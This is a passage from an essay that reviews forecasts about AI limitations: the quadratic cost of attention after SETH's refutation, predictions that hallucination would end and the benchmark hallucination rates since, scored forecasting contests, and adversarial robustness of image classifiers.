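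This first version leaves out the division in the attention formula. They then extended it to standard attention, computed either exactly or to within a fixed percentage. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026), published a month before SETH was refuted, rules out any truly faster method with a nontrivial guarantee on its error.

Alman and Yu made the claim much broader by studying a task instead of attention itself. Given n documents, each described by the keywords it contains, the model has to find the two that are most alike or least alike. Under SETH, no method can always do this in n^(2−ε) steps, so no architecture that fast can either, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also proved that a single attention unit can solve a version of the task that involves deciding whether any pair is above or below a given similarity.

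*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* based a forecast on such results. It said that today's architecture "has a ceiling, and the ceiling is proved", though it noted that the bound on attention depended on a conjecture.

### What the refutation removed

That conjecture was disproved within months. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than N. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model discovered. The theorems about attention still prove that if SETH is true, attention is quadratic, but they no longer establish that attention is quadratic.

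The reductions show how to turn a fast algorithm for attention into a fast one for k-SAT, but there is no known way to turn a fast k-SAT algorithm into a faster method for attention. As Fortnow puts it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of these hypotheses doesn't make their implications false.

Most of the argument also survives if theorists directly assume that the Orthogonal Vectors problem needs about n² steps, because, as Huang and Chen point out, the main proofs about attention go through that problem. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that this conjecture is still open and that the new algorithms are not known to refute it. Chukhin also proves, without any assumption, that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly n² gates to solve the problem once the rows are moderately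 long. Transformers can average over many positions, which such circuits cannot do efficiently, so this result does not establish how much computation attention needs.

The conjecture has nevertheless lost its main support. The remaining evidence is mainly that many people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed, and in October 2026 that kind of evidence proved unreliable for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n integers add up to zero. In notes written two years earlier and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gave the long record of failed attempts as a reason to think that 3SUM needs about n² steps, while admitting that it was not mathematical evidence. Two researchers then solved it in n^1.9992 steps. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) tries to base the quadratic bounds on a new hypothesis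 about puzzles whose conditions get longer as the number of variables grows, which the OpenAI algorithm's guarantee does not cover. This hypothesis has had only weeks of scrutiny, so it deserves less trust than people gave SETH.

The 3SUM result is also a warning about what a breakthrough would be worth. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², even before counting any extra work per step. Something similar is true of the best exact results for attention. Huang and Chen's algorithm, which can make the error as small as one likes, takes roughly

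n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

steps, where d is the length of each query and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. That is close to n for two or three numbers and n^1.5 for six or seven. Queries in real models often have 128 numbers, which gives n^1.97. At a million tokens this would save about a third of the comparisons, and the factors that the formula leaves out would almost certainly cost far more than that.

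The proofs of a quadratic worst case did not rule out the improvements that developers made. They apply to methods that work on every possible input, including ones built to be difficult, and describe growth as the input length n increases without limit. FlashAttention makes each comparison faster, and learned sparse attention relies on only a few tokens mattering at once in ordinary text.

### The verdict on the cost of attention

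Under the strict reading, the limitation is not fixed as of December 2026. Nobody has a practical method that computes standard attention accurately on every input without the number of steps growing almost as fast as the square of the input's length. Since October there has been less reason to say that nobody ever will find one.

Transformers' inability to take in a whole book was fixed in practice less than four years after GPT-3, though the errors on long inputs showed that a model can accept a long text without using it reliably. Hybrids and sparse attention have reduced the disproportionate computation that long texts require, but most of them still have a smaller quadratic term.

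## Hallucination: the forecasts with the clearest deadlines

A language model hallucinates when it writes something plausible but false. OpenAI reports in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that when it asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, the chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles. Some researchers also count as hallucinations answers that contradict the text the model was given, such as a summary with an invented detail.

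Hallucination became widely known soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and by 2023 people who built or studied language models were publicly predicting that it would end. Several gave a deadline, which is rare among forecasts about neural networks. They were less clear about whether they meant fewer hallucinations, hardly any, or none.

### Promises and denials, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in New Delhi in June 2023 that "we will get the hallucination problem to a much, much better place". He thought it would take "a year and a half, two years", which put the deadline between December 2024 and June 2025. By then, he expected, people "won't still talk about these". *Tech experts are starting to doubt...* (O'Brien, 2023) reported his remarks.

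In the same month Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and Gary Marcus said he had offered to bet Suleyman $25,000 and got no reply. Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still makes mistakes 20% of the time. Crovitz also forecast that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up, a wording that almost any improvement would satisfy. Crovitz had a commercial interest in the subject as co-head of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in a chatbot.

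Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop, called hallucination "obviously solvable" at a conference in April 2024. When pressed for a date, Habib answered "Within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*).

Others expected no fix. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien "This isn't fixable" and blamed a mismatch between the technology and what companies wanted to use it for. In GZERO Media's *Can we trust AI to tell the truth?* (2023), Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate if it was "just a bigger version trained on more data", and that the same would be true of GPT-6.

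### Is the architecture to blame?

Bender argued that language models only ever make things up, because they repeatedly choose a likely next word, and that when their output is correct, it is "by chance". eDiscovery Today's *Probability That Hallucinations Will Go Away* (2026) similarly describes hallucinations as a natural consequence of predicting text from statistics.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample to the idea that such errors are unavoidable. A model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though few people would find it useful. The paper's explanation of why real models hallucinate does not depend on attention, or even on predicting one word at a time, so it also applies to recurrent networks and hybrids. If this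 explanation is right, hallucination comes mostly from the two stages of training rather than from the architecture. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large collection of text, and in post-training, developers adjust its behaviour.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random, plausible errors. The pretrained model can act as the judge. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

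error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at this threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because gradient descent would raise or lower all those probabilities together if that improved the predictions.

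The proof of the inequality covers both kinds of mistake in judging whether a statement is valid. If the model labels a false statement valid, it must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If the model labels true statements invalid, it gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model still gives about the right total probability to everything it labels invalid, so most of that total must go to false statements.

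A question about a person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The term |V|/|E| is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will get at least 19.5% of birthdays wrong when it writes them.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it can only memorise the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Einstein's birthday appears so often that large models rarely get it wrong.

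Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The theorem covers only calibrated models, so despite the title, it does not predict that the problem will last forever. It also did not consider models that can answer "I don't know". The 2025 paper includes that option and concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no post-training.

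### What post-training changes

Calibration also has an everyday meaning, which Habib used. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Charts that OpenAI published in 2023, and that Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was much worse afterwards.

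Habib based the one-year forecast on this pattern. If a pretrained model's confidence already shows which of its answers are likely to be true, developers only have to preserve that information when they train the model on people's preferences. The pattern is also evidence against Bender's remark that correct answers are due to chance, since a model that was right only by chance could not be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

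But preserving calibration is not enough if training still rewards guessing, as it does when tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose that each question should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

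p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline.

OpenAI illustrates the trade-off with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

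By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. With one point subtracted for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions, compared with −4 for the newer model. The comparison shows that a model can make far fewer errors without answering more questions correctly, but it does not prove that grading causes hallucinations, because the models differ in other ways too. OpenAI adds that a model need not be larger to make fewer errors. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

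### Error rates, 2023 to 2026

Error rates over these years are hard to track because the tests kept changing. In 2023 NewsGuard tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on known false news stories, and according to Crovitz they spread the falsehoods 80% to 98% of the time. This test measured how easily a user can get a model to repeat a falsehood, so its results can't serve as a baseline for later tests of factual knowledge.

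The most direct comparison with 2023 is the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), which asked whether, by 30 June 2025, OpenAI would release something that hallucinated five times less than the original GPT-4. That date was almost exactly Altman's outer deadline. The question resolved as "no". The page shows a community forecast of 10%, but it also shows a community score of −85.7, where always forecasting 50% would earn zero. Forecasters had therefore probably leaned towards "yes" at the time used for scoring.

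A larger test began in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from a company that tests AI models, introduced 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The accompanying paper, also called *AA-Omniscience* (2025), explains that models have to answer from memory, without search tools. The benchmark has three main measures, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model gets right. The net score is that percentage minus the percentage it gets wrong. The hallucination rate is

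wrong answers / all questions the model did not get right

It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. Any two of these measures determine the third, so we can work out how three of Anthropic's strongest models changed within about a year.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
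| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The figures for Opus 4.1 use its net score of 4.8 from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1, the share of wrong answers fell while the hallucination rate rose. The newer model answered many more questions correctly, but it was less likely to decline to answer when it would otherwise get a question wrong. Someone could use the same two tests to argue either that hallucination had improved or that it had got worse.

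The last row comes from a revised version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most models score lower on this version because it removed questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's improvement is probably larger than it looks.

OpenAI's models started with higher hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra Review*, gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%. These rates are too far apart to come from the same measure, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

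The hallucination rate has to be read alongside the share of questions a model answers correctly, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the benchmark was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A more impressive result came in November from Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that its rate was the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Because the rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, in this case at most 55%, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions. A year earlier, the lowest rate had been a little over 25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

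People usually ask chatbots easier questions than these. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader with web access checking the responses for errors. For GPT-5 Thinking, 1.1% of claims were wrong, and 7.3% of responses contained at least one major error. The figures rose to 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate per response is much higher because a response usually contains several claims.

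Search usually helps, because a model can look up a fact it has not memorised. According to CCStartup, GPT-5 with web access hallucinated less than OpenAI's earlier models in the company's own tests. But search can also return false information. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A model can also misreport a reliable document. In July 2026, a test by the company Vectara found invented or unsupported content in 7% of GPT-5.4's summaries and 3.3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller kind of model. These tests use different questions from AA-Omniscience, so the difference between their rates does not show how much search helps.

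### How the forecasts turned out

The verdicts depend on how large an improvement each person predicted. For Bender and Marcus, the table shows whether they would have been right to deny that models would improve that much.

| Forecast | Improvement | Near elimination | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: by June 2025 | Unclear, but less than fivefold | Wrong | Wrong |
| Suleyman: by 2025 | Right by the end of the year | Right only on easy questions, with a 20% limit | Wrong |
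| Habib: by April 2025 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bender: not fixable | Wrong | Right so far | Right so far |
| Marcus: GPT-5 and GPT-6 will hallucinate | Wrong | Right | Right |

Altman's promise of a "much, much better place" set no threshold. OpenAI's clearest progress came with GPT-5, in August 2025, two months after the later deadline. The claim that people would no longer talk about hallucinations was wrong. By June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. The increase partly reflects wider use of AI, so it is weak evidence about error rates, but it shows that people were still talking about hallucinations.

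Suleyman's deadline could mean the start or the end of 2025. GPT-5 met the forecast on everyday prompts if we use the later date and the 20% limit that Marcus described. But on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Opus 4.1 got 31% of the questions wrong, even though it had the second-highest net score. The unaccepted bet would have been very hard to settle unless it named a test.

Habib got the date wrong. The one-year forecast period ended in the month that OpenAI released o4-mini, which got 75% of SimpleQA questions wrong and almost never declined to answer. Habib had identified a real effect of post-training, though, and OpenAI's later analysis supports the view that models can learn to admit uncertainty.

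Marcus's prediction about GPT-5 came true by OpenAI's own account, since the company wrote that the model's hallucinations "still occur". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor made on conversations that users had flagged as error-prone, but still some. Strictly speaking, these models did not meet Marcus's condition that they be just bigger versions trained on more data, because OpenAI also trains them by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. The outcome therefore supports the broad claim that successors would hallucinate, but does not test the narrower claim about scale.

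Bender's forecast has no deadline, so it could be proven wrong but never conclusively confirmed. Better scores alone do not refute it, because Bender allowed that developers could tune models "to be right more of the time". Bender expected the remaining errors to be harder for readers to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes much the same problem three years later, with users missing errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. But the claim that errors are inherent in the technology looks weaker than it did in 2023, now that Gemini 4 Carbon gives so few wrong answers on a difficult test.

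As of December 2026, the limitation is "reduced". The best models make far fewer false statements, but most still often guess when they should decline. AA-Omniscience allows written reasoning, so its results do not show how well a model does under the strict reading.

### The prediction markets

Bender's remark inspired two markets on Manifold. The market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* shows how difficult "fixed" is to define. Its creator first said the answer would be "no" if they could get a hallucination by copying someone else's prompt. They later said that a reputable report that hallucinations had fallen by 95% or more would be enough for "yes". A model could easily achieve that reduction and still hallucinate on a copied prompt.

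Traders had at one point given "yes" more than 30%, but the price had fallen to 5% around June 2025 and was 8% around November. The correct resolution was "no" under either condition. Models still hallucinated in response to simple questions. A 95% reduction would have been a twentyfold improvement, and OpenAI had not achieved even a fivefold one by the middle of the year. A forecast of 8% therefore has an excellent Brier score of about 0.006.

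The other market, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, applies to the whole product, including web search and citations. Traders gave "yes" a 58% chance around November 2024, 45% around December 2025 and 40% around February 2026. The odds fell while models improved, perhaps because traders had seen earlier deadlines pass.

The latest of those prices came before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. One trader had proposed counting the problem as fixed if a model attempted more than half the questions on SimpleQA and got fewer than about 3% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon may already be close to that standard on a different test, without search. A price of 40% looks too low if the creator adopts such a threshold, but much too high if a single copied prompt can still decide the market, because prompts designed to fool a model will probably still work on some models in 2028.

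## What scored forecasting contests found

Altman's promise about hallucinations and Alexander's image bet may not be typical, since people remember them for being bold and public. Forecasting contests give a fairer sample because the organisers set the questions before anyone knows the answers and count every forecast, including the unremarkable ones. But most contest questions have been about benchmark scores rather than particular weaknesses, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts that a weakness would be fixed.

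### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition math problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions from school, college and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark tests whether an image classifier can still recognize small pictures from a collection called CIFAR-10 after someone has tampered with them.

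Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave a range of probabilities for each score. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with tampering | 70.4% | 66.6% |

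The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. The language model Minerva passed 50% in 2022, three years earlier than they expected. Its developers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the forecast would have looked much better.

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. If such ranges are accurate and the questions are independent, two or more of four results will fall outside them only about 5% of the time. These questions were not fully independent, because a better language model raises both scores. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter.

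Better forecasters would probably have been surprised too. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. They gave about a one in four chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

The gap between forecasts and results widened in the second year. The best MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, compared with the 21% forecast in 2021, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, compared new forecasts that several groups had made in 2022. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. The Metaculus community did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt, whose ranges included both results.

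Steinhardt also estimated the sources of the second year's gain on MATH, which was about 18 percentage points. Training the model on solutions in a clear step-by-step format added about 8 points, a larger model added 5, and more or better-balanced training data added 6, while having less specialised mathematical text reduced the gain by about 1. Steinhardt had listed most of these sources in advance but forgotten that developers would increase the amount of data along with the size of the model.

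Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. Readers disagreed about whether that counted. One pointed out that the rules had excluded calculators and scripts since early 2022, but another found no such rule in the Metaculus question. The contest had paid forecasters and a fixed date, but it had not made clear which kinds of help were allowed.

Steinhardt did not score the 2024 forecasts in his forum posts up to March 2025, which he wrote under the name jsteinhardt. The 2021 forecast for MATH was clearly too low, though. It was 52% for the full benchmark, and by 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-question subset.

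### Why robustness lagged

The CIFAR-10 benchmark was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than forecast. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail. In this test, each picture consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and an attacker may change every value by up to 8. People can still easily recognise the picture. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every permitted change:

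f(x + δ) is correct for all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8

Here x is the picture, δ is the list of changes and f is the classifier.

An opponent makes this much harder than an ordinary test. Suppose a classifier fails on one in 1,000 of the permitted changes to a picture. It will survive a random change 99.9% of the time, but someone who tries 5,000 random changes will find a failure with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

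Real attackers are more efficient because they can use backpropagation to calculate how each colour value affects the error, just as it does for weights in training. They can then change all 3,072 values at once, each in the direction that increases the error.

The usual defence is to attack the network during training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. This helps, but it makes the network less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, from 2024, classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% without one, while the best ordinary network classified 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly.

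That 75.28% was still the record in July 2026. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists scores of 70.7% and 71.1% for classifiers from 2023, so the forecast for June 2022 came true about a year late. By the standards used for the other limitations, this one counts as "reduced".

Even this record may be too high, because a test can count only the failures that its attacks find. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks in 2020 with a combination of four attacks. In all but one case, they measured lower robustness than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Some defences had only hidden the slope that attackers follow, so the original attacks missed harmful changes that still existed.

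Defending a network against one kind of change also does not guarantee that it is safe against others. In another experiment that Talluri reviews, researchers tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve.

Several of the weaknesses in earlier sections involve an opponent who searches for failures. Price and colleagues looked for long carries that would break the Neural GPU, and Marcus looked for prompts that GPT-4o could not draw. Such failures are rarer in a model with a better average score, but a determined person can still find one.

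### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on the subjects or superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

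| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH had been even lower. According to Steinhardt, they were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be at most 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva.

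The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters therefore did not generally underestimate progress, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

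Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well, so this result may not hold for AI benchmarks.

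### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey produced much better forecasts. At the end of 2024, the project AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | End of 2024 | Forecast | End of 2025 |
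|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
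| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some had ignored the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might make their models look dangerous.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given the forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only about $19 billion.

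The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

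People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other forecasters but were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

### Todd's comparison, October 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The same allowance would extend the deadline for Habib's one-year forecast about hallucination to April 2027.

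The errors were largest in mathematics. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best model scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution is correct. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

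Todd's forecasts came from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That was much sooner than the researchers' date of 2054, though still slow. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd puts the best score on the benchmark at 53% by the end of 2025.

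Todd attributes some of these errors to assuming linear growth. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. Someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will forecast 10%.

Todd's comparison may exaggerate how common underestimation was, because it came before many of the deadlines. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is already too low once a model scores 40%, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until its deadline passes. This matters little for forecasts due within ten weeks and much more for those about 2030. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high.

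### From benchmark scores to a named weakness

If forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks, that is some evidence that they also overestimate how long a particular weakness will last. The models that raised the scores on MATH and FrontierMath also got better at long multiplication and at combining facts. GPT-6 Astra's ability to answer without written steps was well ahead of the earlier trend.

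But a benchmark score can rise even if a weakness remains under the strict reading. Much of the gain on MATH came from better use of written steps, which does not fix such a weakness. The contests are therefore evidence about the practical reading at most.

The required success rate matters even more, because a model needs only one success to solve an open problem but has to stop failing to get rid of a weakness. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time. With a 99% success rate, a model will still fail at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. This helps explain how systems that had won medals in mathematics could still make mistakes in long additions.

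Developers also put special effort into the tests contests tend to use. Epoch AI says some people's job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified, yet that was the only benchmark where the 2025 forecasts were too high. Reaching 80% did not mean the remaining failures would disappear quickly.

Forecasters have often been too optimistic when predicting the end of a named weakness or success at a particular task. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that an image model would pass Alexander's prompts in 2023, but none did. In a 2016 survey of 352 experts, the only result outside their 90% range by 2023 was one they had been too optimistic about. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that they had expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a failed forecast that a small model with effectively unlimited context would match GPT-4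 within six months. The market's odds that hallucinations would be fixed by 2028 fell even as models improved.

These examples are few and are not a random sample. Broader collections of AI forecasts do not show a consistent bias towards underestimating progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, cites an earlier review that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

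The contest results are good reason to expect average scores to rise sooner than a cautious expert would predict. They are much weaker evidence that a weakness will soon be fixed when a single remaining failure means it still exists. Only one benchmark in Steinhardt's contest worked this way, and the forecasters were too optimistic about it.

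## Turning the record into a probability

The contests mostly covered benchmark scores, so a base rate for named weaknesses has to come from forecasts about those weaknesses. A forecast can count only if its deadline passed before December 2026. This excludes predictions that something would happen "soon" or never, as well as Rush's bet against the transformer, which will be settled on 1 January 2027. Crovitz's forecast about hallucination in 2024 had a date but was too vague to score.

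That leaves nine forecasts that a weakness would go away and three that one would last. Three of the nine come from Scott Alexander, who gave three different periods for fixing the same image problems in June 2022. He expected a fix within "a few months" and bet that it would come within three years. In *My Bet*, the post that explained the bet, he also predicted that "in a year or two" OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much larger but otherwise hardly different, and that it would solve all the problems.

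| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Practical reading | Strict reading | Route of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: classifiers get 70.4% of altered pictures right | August 2021 | June 2022 | Wrong | Wrong | Different training, a year late |
| Alexander: image prompts fixed in a few months | June 2022 | About the end of 2022 | Wrong | Does not apply | Changed architecture, in 2025 |
| Alexander: a larger DALL-E solves them all | June 2022 | June 2024 | Wrong | Does not apply | Changed architecture, in 2025 |
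| Alexander: three of five image prompts | June 2022 | June 2025 | Right | Does not apply | Changed architecture |
| Metaculus: the same prompts | December 2022 | End of 2023 | Wrong | Does not apply | Changed architecture, in 2025 |
| Gates: math errors largely fixed | March 2023 | March 2025 | Right if tools count | Wrong | Tools |
| Altman: people stop talking about hallucinations | June 2023 | June 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | None yet |
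| Suleyman: hallucinations largely eliminated | June 2023 | End of 2025 | Wrong, except on easy questions | Wrong | None yet |
| Habib: hallucination solved | April 2024 | April 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | None yet |
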